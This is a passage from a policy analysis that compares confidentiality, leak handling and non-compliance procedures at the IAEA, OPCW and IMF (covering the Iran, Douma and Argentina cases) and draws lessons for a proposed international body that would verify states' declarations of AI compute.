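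The Board usually gets much less than that. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020), the secretariat reported that it could no longer conclude that all nuclear material in one state remained in peaceful activities. The summary did not name the state, even though the report was marked for official use only. The report later appeared on a public website, so the precaution was reasonable.

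Paragraph 5 allows the Agency to publish only "summarized information" on the nuclear material under safeguards, and only if the Board decides to publish it and the states directly concerned agree. Varland could therefore veto the publication of its own national total, whereas an EU member state has no such veto over the totals in the Commission's database. The template does not define "directly concerned", and on a strict reading a combined figure for thirty countries might need the consent of all thirty. In practice, the Agency's annual reports give world totals by type of agreement instead of by country.

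A state can publish its own figures, because paragraph 5 binds only the Agency. Nine states agreed in the late 1990s to publish yearly figures for their civil plutonium, and the Agency circulates them. A compute body could also let states publish their own figures, although the states with the most to hide would presumably be the least likely to do so.

The template also has a rule for military secrets. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its other commitments allow, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. Under paragraph 14, it must keep the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of this material, but the Agency gets no classified knowledge of the activity. Under a similar rule, Varland would declare the 4,000 older chips at its air base without giving an address or a user. However, inspectors do not check the material while it is in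 military use, and that gap would probably be too large for an agreement that limited military as well as civilian AI.

### When the Agency can break its silence

Suppose inspectors find that Varland has been enriching uranium in secret. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, they report the non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on Varland to remedy the violation and reports the matter to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the Agency's assistance if Varland does not act within a reasonable time.

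Under paragraph 19 of the template, the Board may make the same reports without proof that material was diverted, if it concludes that the Agency is "not able to verify" that all the material has stayed out of weapons. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. If the reports required proof of diversion, a state could prevent them by locking inspectors out.

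A compute body would want a similar exception but would have to word it carefully. The Agency can use "not able to verify" as a warning sign because its methods normally work. A new body with immature methods might be unable to verify the declarations of almost any state, so the exception would apply to nearly all of them. The body could instead apply the exception only when a state has refused a specific check that the body has carried out successfully elsewhere.

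These decisions are political. The Board needs only a simple majority of the members voting, and under paragraph 22 a state cannot take a paragraph 19 finding to arbitration. The Board also has some freedom over timing, even though under Article XII.C it "shall" report non-compliance. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report the case to the Security Council until February 2006.

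Neither text specifies how much confidential detail the Board may include in its report. Neither has a separate exception for telling the public, although a report to every UN member is unlikely to stay private for long. The existing exception does not cover minor misreporting, which remains confidential between the state and the Agency unless the secretariat thinks the Board needs to know.

### The reports on Iran

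On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council at that meeting. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month.

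The attack must have taken far longer than a day to prepare, so its timing does not show that the vote caused it. Iran still sees a connection between the Agency's reporting and the hostility it faces. According to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Iran has repeatedly complained that others use the Agency to create an Iranian "threat" and to justify resolutions against it.

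Reports to the Board can be very detailed when a state is in dispute with the Agency. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report from 13 November 2026. The report covers an inspection at the Bushehr power plant on 12–15 September, quotes Iran's reasons for refusing other inspections, and discusses an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited. The Agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

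The Agency puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, but it has been unable to verify the stock since the June 2025 bombing. Readers can use that figure to estimate how many weapons the stock could supply. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. The Agency's rule of thumb is that 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium could be enough for one weapon, so the stock could be enough for ten. Director General Rafael Grossi has also said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one.

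### Leaks to the press and the accusation against Grossi

Confidential reports on Iran reach the press quickly. The Associated Press had seen the November report on the day the Agency circulated it. Reuters had seen it too, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Sputnik reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks and called them an intentional flaw in the Agency's management. The source of the leaks has not been established. It could be someone on the Agency's staff or a diplomat from any government that received the reports.

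Iran's more serious accusation is against Grossi personally. In early November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become an enemy and was "relaying information on to them". *İran*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the charge as sharing secret or sensitive information. Neither that report nor Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) mentions a document, a date or an example to support it. According to Prensa Latina, the Agency did not immediately respond.

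But Iran's adversaries can read about its nuclear programme without a leak. The United States sits on the Board, and Israel is a member of the Agency. Paragraph 5 mentions only the Board and the staff as readers, yet the Associated Press describes the November report as circulated to member states. If so, both countries that bombed Iran could read it through official channels. Iran would have reason to worry about where its data goes even if Eslami's accusation were entirely false.

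Governments on the Board can also make information public themselves, because paragraph 5 does not require them to keep it secret. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany stated that the Agency had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Outsiders benefit from such disclosures, but a compute body that wanted tighter control would have to bind its board members as well as its staff, and it would be hard to punish a government that broke the rule.

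The Agency would also find it difficult to disprove Eslami's charge in public, because it could hardly publish a list of who had read which Iranian file without disclosing more about the files. A compute body could give each state a log of who had opened its entries. The log would not show whether an official had passed on information from memory, but both the state and the body could check it.

Outsiders can also get around confidentiality rules by paying for information. Iran complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality. Associated Press does not report that the reward was aimed at Agency staff. Still, Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, so the full reward would equal more than 150 years' pay at the higher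 salary.

### What happened to cooperation

Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency under a law enacted in July 2025. According to Xinhua, Iran cited security concerns and the Agency's failure to condemn the strikes. In September 2026, Grossi said that the Agency had no contact with Iran and no information, and that Iran had told it that it would not cooperate until wider negotiations produced a deal (Haberler, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi*, 2026).

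Iran argued that month that routine inspections during continuing attacks would be "irrational" and "materially impracticable", in the words of *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. A new war had begun on 28 February, which also damaged nuclear facilities. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

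Murphy reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November meeting. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that Grossi saw no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran still says it has a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions permit.

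Iran's case is weak evidence that leaks destroy cooperation. Iran was complaining about the detail in the Agency's reports by 2021, years before it suspended cooperation. The suspension followed a bombing campaign, and the reasons Iran has given since are mostly about military threats. Leaks probably made Iran trust the Agency less, but nobody can tell from this case how much difference they made on their own.

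Iran told the Agency about the Isfahan plant in June 2025, and inspectors had to cancel their first visit because the strikes began on the day they were due. A state that expects an attack has a strong reason to withhold a location, whatever the confidentiality rules are. This matters less for large data centres, whose addresses are usually known already, but if Varland expected an attack, it would have the same reason to withhold the lines in its declaration that show which buildings are most important.

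### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The nuclear rules show that an international body can hold detailed declarations from rival states, limit access to those who need to know, and still report cheating. A body that collects data on AI compute could fairly easily adopt the practices of reading sensitive documents on site and anonymising samples. Chips are simpler than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can count them without measurement error.

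The most important difference between the Agency and an AI body may be which states have to declare. The full safeguards system applies to states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty have only voluntary agreements, which exclude their military stocks. An AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China to achieve much. The strongest powers would therefore have to accept obligations that they have never accepted at the Agency, and the Agency's confidentiality rules have not been tested under those conditions.

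Ownership also differs, mainly because AI companies are racing each other and because a chip's owner, operator and user may come from different countries. Private ownership is less of a problem. Private companies own most AI chips, but they also own many nuclear plants, and the American regulator's rules show how a government can act for them. At Varland's inland site, a US cloud company owns chips that local banks and hospitals use. To publish a summary, the body would have to decide whether the United States was "directly concerned", and neither the cloud company nor the banks would have a vote on that question.

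Inspectors of AI would also need to know more about how the hardware is used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would learn less from counting hardware than from measuring uranium. Enriching uranium leaves physical traces that inspectors can collect with a swab. To learn what a cluster has been used for, they would probably need its records, the information that companies most want to protect.

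Staff would be harder to keep. Senior machine-learning engineers at the leading companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, according to the same paper, so an inspector could leave to join one of these companies just after visiting its competitors' data centres. A secrecy clause would forbid her to hand over files, but she would still remember how a rival had arranged its chips. Waiting periods before such moves would help, but would make recruitment even harder.

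Because AI develops quickly, some declarations about compute would become less sensitive within a few years. A list of chips loses much of its value to a competitor as newer chips replace them, whereas a figure for plutonium stays sensitive for decades. A compute body could therefore release old entries after perhaps five years, except those that would still help an attacker, such as the layout of a site's power supply. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, see this speed mainly as a burden because inspection procedures would need constant revision.

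## Classified files and leaks at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks whether states are complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997. Many chemicals that can be used in weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics or dyes, so its inspectors visit private factories as well as military sites, and they may see how a company makes its products and who buys them. Inspectors at an AI data centre would be in a similar position. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose modelling an AI inspectorate on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry.

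The OPCW's secrecy rules are probably the most detailed of any arms-control body. The basic rules are in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) explains how to apply them in more than 60 pages. According to the policy, the rules are needed because inspections are intrusive. States must reveal enough to show that they are complying, and in return they want assurance that the information will be kept confidential.

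The rules also cover inspectors' clothing and equipment, because dust on a jacket or a filter can reveal what a factory makes. Inspectors may have to change clothes or leave equipment behind. They are not allowed to record trade secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. At a data centre, the main worry would be phones and laptops.

### Three levels of classification

The OPCW sorts confidential information by how much harm its disclosure would do. The last column of the table lists possible classifications for Varland's entries.

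| Level | Harm from disclosure | OPCW examples | Possible compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | some harm to a state, company or the treaty | general reports on inspections, routine letters | Varland's national total |
| Protected | substantial damage | inspection reports, unpublished details of production | chips and power capacity at each site |
| Highly Protected | serious damage | site plans, samples, customer lists with quantities sold | main users, layout of the power supply |

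Each state chooses which of the three levels applies to its own declaration, and the Director-General classifies what the secretariat writes. The policy gives criteria for each level but leaves the primary authority with the state, so Varland could mark its whole declaration Highly Protected, including street addresses that are already public. A compute body might want its secretariat to be able to challenge such a choice, because staff will find it hard to work if they have to treat everything as top secret.

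### Who can read a declaration

The Annex allows access within the secretariat only on a need-to-know basis. Every job description specifies which confidential information the post requires. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read files about that state. As far as possible, it stores the files in a form that does not identify the factory they describe.

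The rules give other governments much more access. Under the Annex, the secretariat routinely gives states' initial and annual declarations to the other members, even when they carry the highest classification. Neither the EU nor the IAEA shares declarations so freely. Under the OPCW's rules, the United States and China would both routinely receive Varland's declaration.

This is easier to accept for chemical weapons than it would be for AI chips. The Convention requires states to destroy their chemical weapons, so a state that complies should eventually have none left to hide. But a state that complies with a limit on AI training could still own a large and valuable stock of chips, which its rivals would like to know about.

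The Convention requires governments that receive the data to keep it confidential and use it only in connection with the treaty. If the OPCW asks, they must explain how they handle the data and name the people who received it. The IAEA's template has no such rule for the members of its Board. But if a government leaks data, the Director-General can do little more than raise the matter with the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board, and ask the government to take legal action.

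### Three routes for releasing information

The Annex permits release outside the organisation in three ways:

1. The OPCW may publish general information about how the treaty is working, in line with decisions of the Executive Council or of the Conference, in which all members sit.
2. It may release any information if the state concerned expressly consents.
3. It may release classified information through approved procedures, but only as far as the treaty requires.

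Of the disclosure routes, the one for classified information matters most in cases of wrongdoing. The Director-General drafts a proposal, seeks the state's written consent and puts the proposal to the Council or the Conference. The recipient must have a need to know, so the information is more likely to go to the UN Security Council than to the public. A state is not allowed to refuse consent to escape its obligations, but the policy does not specify who judges its motive.

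A false declaration gets the same protection as a true one, because the policy defines information to include what is "incorrect, false or inaccurate". However, states may not use classification to conceal non-compliance, and the OPCW can discuss misreporting without publishing the declaration itself. Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons after it joined the Convention in 2013. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), the OPCW has since learned of more than 100 others that may have been involved. It still refuses to certify the declaration as complete and reports 19 unresolved issues that it calls serious. A compute body could likewise announce how many questions about Varland's declaration remain open and how serious they are, without revealing any chip counts.

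### What happens after a leak

OPCW staff may never disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. The Annex also requires each of them to sign a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that there are about 100 inspectors, who can serve for at most seven years. If departures are spread evenly, about 14 inspectors leave each year with knowledge from several years of factory visits.

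The Director-General must investigate when there is sufficient indication of a violation, or whenever a member state alleges a breach. The policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure, "regardless of the intention or the consequences". Former staff may face a written censure, a ban on future employment or the loss of benefits such as their provident fund. The Director-General can impose these penalties without consulting the disciplinary committee. In serious cases, the Director-General can also lift a person's immunity so that a national court can try them.

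If a breach involves both a state and the organisation, a separate Confidentiality Commission considers the dispute. Its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from the secretariat. They try mediation first. If that fails, they write a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in dispute can agree beforehand to binding arbitration.

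The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025 (*Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, 2025). It would let a state like Varland complain to people who do not work for the Director-General. However, the Confidentiality Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so Varland could win its case and still get no compensation from the organisation. An inspector with a grievance cannot bring a case to the Commission.

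### The Douma attack and the official reports

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government for a chemical attack and bombed Syria a week later. Syria and its ally Russia denied that government forces had used chemical weapons and accused the rebels of staging the scene.

The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used a chemical weapon in Douma, but the mission had no authority to say who. The OPCW released an interim report on 6 July 2018 and the final report on 1 March 2019 (OPCW, *Douma*). In the final report, the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine. It also considered it possible that the chlorine came from two yellow gas cylinders found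 at the scene (Al-Bab, *Leaked OPCW documents*, 2019).

In January 2023 a different OPCW team, which had the authority to name a culprit, attributed the attack to the Syrian air force. It concluded that at least one helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army unit.

### What the dissenting inspectors claimed

Around 13 May 2019, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics who disputed the official account, published an internal engineering assessment of the cylinders on its website. Ian Henderson, the OPCW inspector who wrote it, considered it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If he was right, the rebels might have staged the attack. The OPCW suspended Henderson two days later, shortly before his contract was due to end.

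In October 2019 a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, presented his evidence to a sympathetic panel in Brussels under the name "Alex". He had been the main author of the first draft of the interim report. WikiLeaks published an email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, according to Al-Bab, and more followed.

Whelan's most serious complaint is that the final report does not mention the German military toxicologists whom members of the mission consulted in June 2018. Maté (2026) reports in *‘Highly Protected’* that these experts thought the victims' rapid deaths and the foam at their mouths did not fit chlorine poisoning. The head of the OPCW's laboratory at the time recorded that they had also raised the possibility of a staged attack. Maté writes for The Grayzone, an outlet that has campaigned for the inspectors, but his article quotes the documents. Whelan (2026) adds that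 the report left out a finding that levels of certain chlorine compounds at the scene were no higher than expected in nature.

Whelan writes that he objected to bias in the investigation and was not necessarily disputing that a chemical attack happened. *How the OPCW’s investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, a paper by other critics, went much further and called for an independent re-examination of all the organisation's earlier investigations of alleged chemical attacks in Syria.

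### The OPCW's answer

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, defended leaving out Henderson's assessment by saying that it "pointed at possible attribution", SABC News reported. Attribution was outside the fact-finding mission's remit, so the OPCW told Henderson to pass the document to the new team that would investigate responsibility. This explanation is only partly convincing. Whether a cylinder fell from the sky bears on who was responsible, but also on whether there was an attack at all, which the mission did have to decide.

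The OPCW's other answer, that the dissenters had seen only part of the evidence, is stronger. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) states that the mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, when Henderson was no longer assisting it and Whelan had left or was about to leave. In that period the mission consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy and received the results of sampling. The report also states that Whelan confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report.

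The OPCW has been less forthcoming about toxicology. The 2023 report cited another toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine in very high concentrations. Maté objects that this expert assessed only witness accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos. During a later court case, the OPCW acknowledged that the final report had not included the German experts' "Highly Protected" information. Maté calls this an admission of suppression, but in the sentence he quotes, the OPCW does not concede that the omission was wrong or that the information would have changed the result.

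Overall, the evidence favours the OPCW's conclusion that there was a chemical attack. Its later investigations drew on far more material than the dissenters had, and its attribution team identified an airbase and a military unit. The German assessment is still contrary evidence, and the final report should have mentioned it and explained why the mission reached a different view.

Syria's new government has cooperated with the OPCW since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. On 23 November 2026, the state news agency reported that survivors of chemical attacks "carried out by the deposed regime" were taking part in OPCW meetings (Ahmad 2026, *Survivors of deposed regime's chemical attacks participate in OPCW meetings*). This adds little to the evidence on Douma, because the new government has its own reasons to blame Assad. The more than 50,000 pages of documents it has handed over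 may prove more useful.

### The breach inquiry and the tribunal

Arias opened the inquiry into the leak in July 2019. His deputy led it with help from two outside investigators, according to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (Melono, 2020). They interviewed 29 people, but neither Henderson nor Whelan gave evidence. Henderson and Whelan appear as Inspectors A and B in the version of the inquiry's report published in February 2020.

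The inquiry found that Henderson had hired university professors to help with his study after the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he claimed held only public material, but it contained Highly Protected documents and images. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents. Whelan continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after his contract ended in August 2018.

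The inquiry called these breaches "deliberate and premeditated", but it did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website. Someone else may have leaked it. Al-Bab points out that on 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the leak, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made remarkably similar points about the cylinders. Perhaps Russia already had the assessment, although its experts could have reached those points on their own.

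Arias told member states that the two men were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. According to a United Nations (2020) document, one of the inspectors had himself rejected the word "whistleblower" and spoken highly of the OPCW and its staff. In April 2020 Syria sent written questions about the inquiry and asked for the answers to appear on the OPCW's public website (Syrian Mission to the OPCW's *Note Verbal* (2020)).

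Whelan received a censure and a lifetime ban from OPCW employment, and challenged both at the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in about November 2025. *Whistleblower Vindicated*, a newsletter by kevorkalmassian that supports Whelan, reports that the judges set aside the disciplinary decisions because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. They awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. He had originally asked for €350,000. Even this newsletter accepts that the ruling, which concerned how the OPCW punished Whelan, did not settle the dispute over the Douma evidence.

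### What an inspector could do without leaking

Whelan tried to complain internally. He wrote to Arias in March 2019, soon after the final report, and again in April. He also asked a senior director for help getting a meeting. In June Arias replied with a letter that, by Whelan's account, addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan emailed two former colleagues in August, Arias's chief of cabinet told them that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person".

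This is one side's account, though Whelan quotes correspondence that the OPCW submitted to the tribunal. The OPCW had some reason to be wary of a former employee who was still discussing classified material. Even so, the rules gave Whelan few options. The Annex contains no exception for staff who believe a report is wrong. The need-to-know rule limits whom they may consult even within the OPCW, and the Confidentiality Commission hears disputes between states and the organisation. That leaves staff to take their concerns to the Director-General, who in this case was responsible for the disputed report, ordered the inquiry into the leak and decided the penalty.

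Complaints made before publication seem to have worked better. According to Maté, a protest email from Whelan in June 2018 stopped senior officials from releasing a rewritten interim report that overstated the evidence. Henderson could also give his assessment to the attribution team, but that team did not report on Douma until January 2023.

The leaks forced the OPCW to respond, and without them the public might never have heard of the German toxicologists. But the leaks were a poor way to find out the truth, because documents came out in pieces over several weeks, through groups that had already made up their minds. Whelan's draft listed an incident unrelated to chemicals as one possible explanation for the deaths, but before anyone could read it, reports were circulating that this was its conclusion. The OPCW could not easily correct such errors because the relevant evidence was still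 classified and its experts were anonymous.

An internal route to someone outside the Director-General's control would probably have served everyone better. A small panel with access to the whole file could have read the German assessment and told member states within a few months whether the mission had good reason to leave it out. The panel might have sided with the OPCW, and Whelan might have leaked the documents anyway, but member states would then have had an independent opinion to weigh against the leaks. A compute body would need a similar panel, because a secretariat that accuses Varland of hiding 20,000 chips and cannot publish its evidence will face the same suspicion.

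### The attempted intrusion of April 2018

Outsiders have also threatened the OPCW's files. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that its military intelligence service had stopped an attempt that April to break into the organisation's network. It blamed four Russian military intelligence officers, whom it had expelled. Russia denied the accusation. Al-Bab reports that the men were trying to get into the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters, and that, according to Arias, the organisation had been targeted before.

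The OPCW was working on Douma and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England at the time. Russia was a member and already received much information through official channels, so membership evidently does not remove the motive to spy. A compute body would be at least as attractive a target, because an intruder could learn about chips in fifty countries by breaking into one secretariat instead of fifty ministries. Need-to-know rules would not stop someone already inside the network.

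A day after the car-park incident, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the Skripal case. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical that NATO countries had once used in their armed forces, and suggested that this was the real poison. A few days later the OPCW had to explain in public that the laboratory had found BZ in a control sample, which the OPCW had sent to check the laboratory's work.

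## Financial data reported to the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to states in financial trouble and reviews its members' economies, so it depends on figures that governments supply about themselves. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks, 63 of which own it, according to *The central banking contribution to international statistics*. It holds confidential data on the world's largest commercial banks. The IMF has a public procedure against members that send it false figures, and the BIS has strict rules on who may reuse the data it holds.

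### What members must tell the Fund

Article VIII, Section 5 of the Fund's founding treaty requires members to supply the economic information the Fund needs. Under the 1944 text (copy held by the National Library of New Zealand), members are to be as detailed and accurate "as is practicable" and to avoid mere estimates. The original list of required information mostly covered gold, trade and exchange rates, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Inadequate statistics and faulty analysis*.

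The IMF's 2004 decision, *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5*, requires members to report twelve kinds of data, including the money supply, interest rates, government finances, foreign debt, consumer prices and gross domestic product (GDP). The IMF's *Furnishing of Information* contains the version the Fund adopted in April 2024, which has 27 items. The last five apply only to members with systemically important financial sectors.

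The treaty also doesn't require members to give information in such detail that it discloses "the affairs of individuals or corporations". Under the U.S. Code's *Obtaining and furnishing information to the Fund*, the president may compel anyone to provide figures that the Fund has requested, but the government may not pass them on in that much detail. An American bank might have to tell the government what it has lent abroad, but the Fund would receive only a total for many banks.

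The Fund loses little information under this clause, because a price index or a trade balance combines figures from thousands of firms. AI compute is much more concentrated. Varland's harbour site, which belongs to one company, has 40,000 of the country's 73,000 H100-equivalents, or 55%. If a compute treaty had the same clause, Varland could refuse to report any site separately and could argue that even its national total reveals too much about one company. The body would then receive at most one number per country, which is too little to check compliance.

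### How the Fund deals with inaccurate data

Under the 2004 decision, sending inaccurate data counts as failing to send data. The Managing Director, who heads the staff, handles the early steps in private. The Executive Board, which represents the member states, then decides whether a breach has occurred.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the member about the error | Managing Director | no fixed limit | nothing |
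| Notice that a report will follow | Managing Director | at least one month to answer | nothing |
| Report on the suspected breach | Managing Director | Board considers it within 90 days | nothing |
| Finding of breach, usually with a list of corrections | Executive Board | a deadline for each correction | an announcement |
| Statement of concern (optional) | Executive Board | a fixed period to respond | an announcement |
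| Declaration of censure | Executive Board | possibly a new deadline | an announcement |
| Loss of access to the Fund's general resources | Executive Board | six months before the next step | an announcement |
| Suspension of voting rights | the Fund | six months before expulsion proceedings can start | an announcement |

The Managing Director's report must include the accused state's response. Before the Board meets, the state can propose its own corrections and timetable. It can also ask the Fund for technical help. If the state misses a deadline, the Board may extend it, add further corrections or move to censure. None of the penalties is automatic, so a state with allies on the Board may get more time than others.

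The IMF publicly announces every Board decision on a breach, after the Board reviews the text. The member cannot veto the announcement, whereas a state under nuclear safeguards can block the publication of a summary of its own material. The IMF's *Publication of Reports* records that directors reviewed this policy in 2000 and kept it, although some wanted to consider how much an error mattered before publishing it.

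The Fund now has a narrow exception of that kind for figures that a state reports to show that it has met the conditions of a loan or similar programme. If the Board judges the deviation from those conditions to be trivial, it takes no further action and the Fund doesn't publish the finding.

A compute body would also want to ignore trivial errors, but a simple percentage threshold would be easy to exploit. If the body didn't announce errors below 2%, Varland could leave out its air base, which has about 1.6% of the national total, every year without any announcement. Limiting the exception to miscounts at declared sites would be safer.

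The procedure deals only with false figures from members, so it would not catch tampering by an institution's own staff, which has happened at the World Bank.

### Inability and unwillingness

A member has to provide information only to the best of its ability, and the Fund gives it "the benefit of any doubt". A poor country with few statisticians doesn't break the rules by sending an inaccurate estimate of its GDP. A member that can't produce final figures must send provisional ones.

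The burden of proof depends on whether a state sends no data or inaccurate data. A state that sends nothing has to show that it can't supply the data. If a state sends inaccurate data, the Managing Director first consults it to find out whether the error comes from a lack of capacity. The state has to show that it could not have done better only if there is no reason to think that a lack of capacity caused the error, and it then has at least a month to do so. When the Board accepts that a state was unable to comply, it may call on the state to strengthen its statistics and ask the Managing Director for progress reports.

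The test for a breach is whether the state could have provided better figures, so the Board doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive it. Fund staff can examine a statistical office's budget and methods, but they would rarely find written orders to falsify a number. Breach is also a milder accusation than fraud, which probably makes it easier for a board of governments to agree on a finding.

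Suppose Varland's declaration omits the 6,000 older chips at its inland site. If the American company that owns them never told Varland's government about them, and no law required it to, Varland was unable to report them. Under the Fund's approach, Varland would get help writing such a law. But if Varland's customs office had a record of the chips, the omission would be a breach.

A state that wanted to hide compute could deliberately keep its reporting laws weak and claim every year that it was unable to report. A compute body should therefore accept this excuse only for a limited time, perhaps for a state's first two declarations. This would not be harsh, because counting chips takes far less expertise than measuring prices across a whole country. Accepting the excuse is also riskier when the data are used to check compliance with a limit on AI training, because the states with the most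 to hide would use it too.

### Argentina's inflation and output figures

Economists, politicians and the Fund had disputed Argentina's official figures since 2007, according to MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013). The Fund objected to the consumer price index for Greater Buenos Aires and to the GDP data. Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s improved inflation data passes IMF test* reports that critics had long accused the statistics agency, Indec, of manipulating inflation data to make the economy look healthier. President Cristina Fernández denied any wrongdoing.

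False inflation figures can also distort growth figures. Statisticians calculate real growth by removing the effect of higher prices from the increase in the money value of output. Suppose the money value of output rises by 30% in a year when prices rise by 25%. Real output has grown by 1.30 ÷ 1.25 − 1 = 4%. If the statistics office uses a false price rise of 10%, it will calculate growth as 1.30 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or about 18%.

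The Fund was slow to act. In January 2013 its regular review of Argentina's economy was 62 months late (IMF, 2013), so it had been due in about November 2007. The Board found Argentina in breach in July 2011 and welcomed the country's promise to work with Fund staff on better data (IMF, 2011). In February 2012 the Board regretted "the absence of progress" on the price index (IMF, 2012). It issued a statement of concern on 17 September 2012 and a declaration of censure on 1 February 2013, more than 18 months after finding the breach.

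Argentina was the first member to receive a censure of this kind, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*. Its economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, called the censure a "double standard" but promised a new method for measuring inflation from the last quarter of 2013 (Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method*).

The censure gave Argentina until 29 September 2013 to correct both sets of figures, and Argentina missed the deadline. The Board could then have started the process of barring it from borrowing, but in December it set a new timetable instead. Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF* reports that Argentina had to publish a new national price index and revised GDP estimates by the end of March 2014, and take further steps by the end of September 2014 and February 2015. LatinNews' *Back in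 from the cold?* (2013) describes this as a softer line from the Fund, whose head, Christine Lagarde, had earlier threatened a "red card".

The softer line seems to have worked fairly well. In December 2014 the Board recognised that Argentina had taken every step due by the end of September (IMF 2014). But the censure was still in place when Mauricio Macri, who had campaigned on improving Indec, became president in December 2015. The Board accepted the GDP figures in August 2016. On 9 November 2016, more than five years after the finding of breach, it accepted the price index and lifted the censure (IMF 2016).

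It's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the censure. Some of the corrections came while Fernández was still in office, so the pressure may well have helped. But Lagarde credited the new administration, and Macri had his own reasons to discredit the old figures.

The Fund revealed very little in the process. Its censure notice (IMF (2013)) is a few paragraphs long. It names the two indicators, the breach and the deadline, but contains no inflation estimate by the Fund, no staff analysis and no Argentine documents. The Board also received informal updates on Argentina's economy between 2013 and 2015, which the Fund would not normally release. The Fund published them in 2016 at the request of Macri's government, according to The Peninsula. A new government could therefore waive the secrecy of papers about its predecessor. A compute body might allow the same, since a new government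 in Varland could have good reason to expose a false declaration by the old one.

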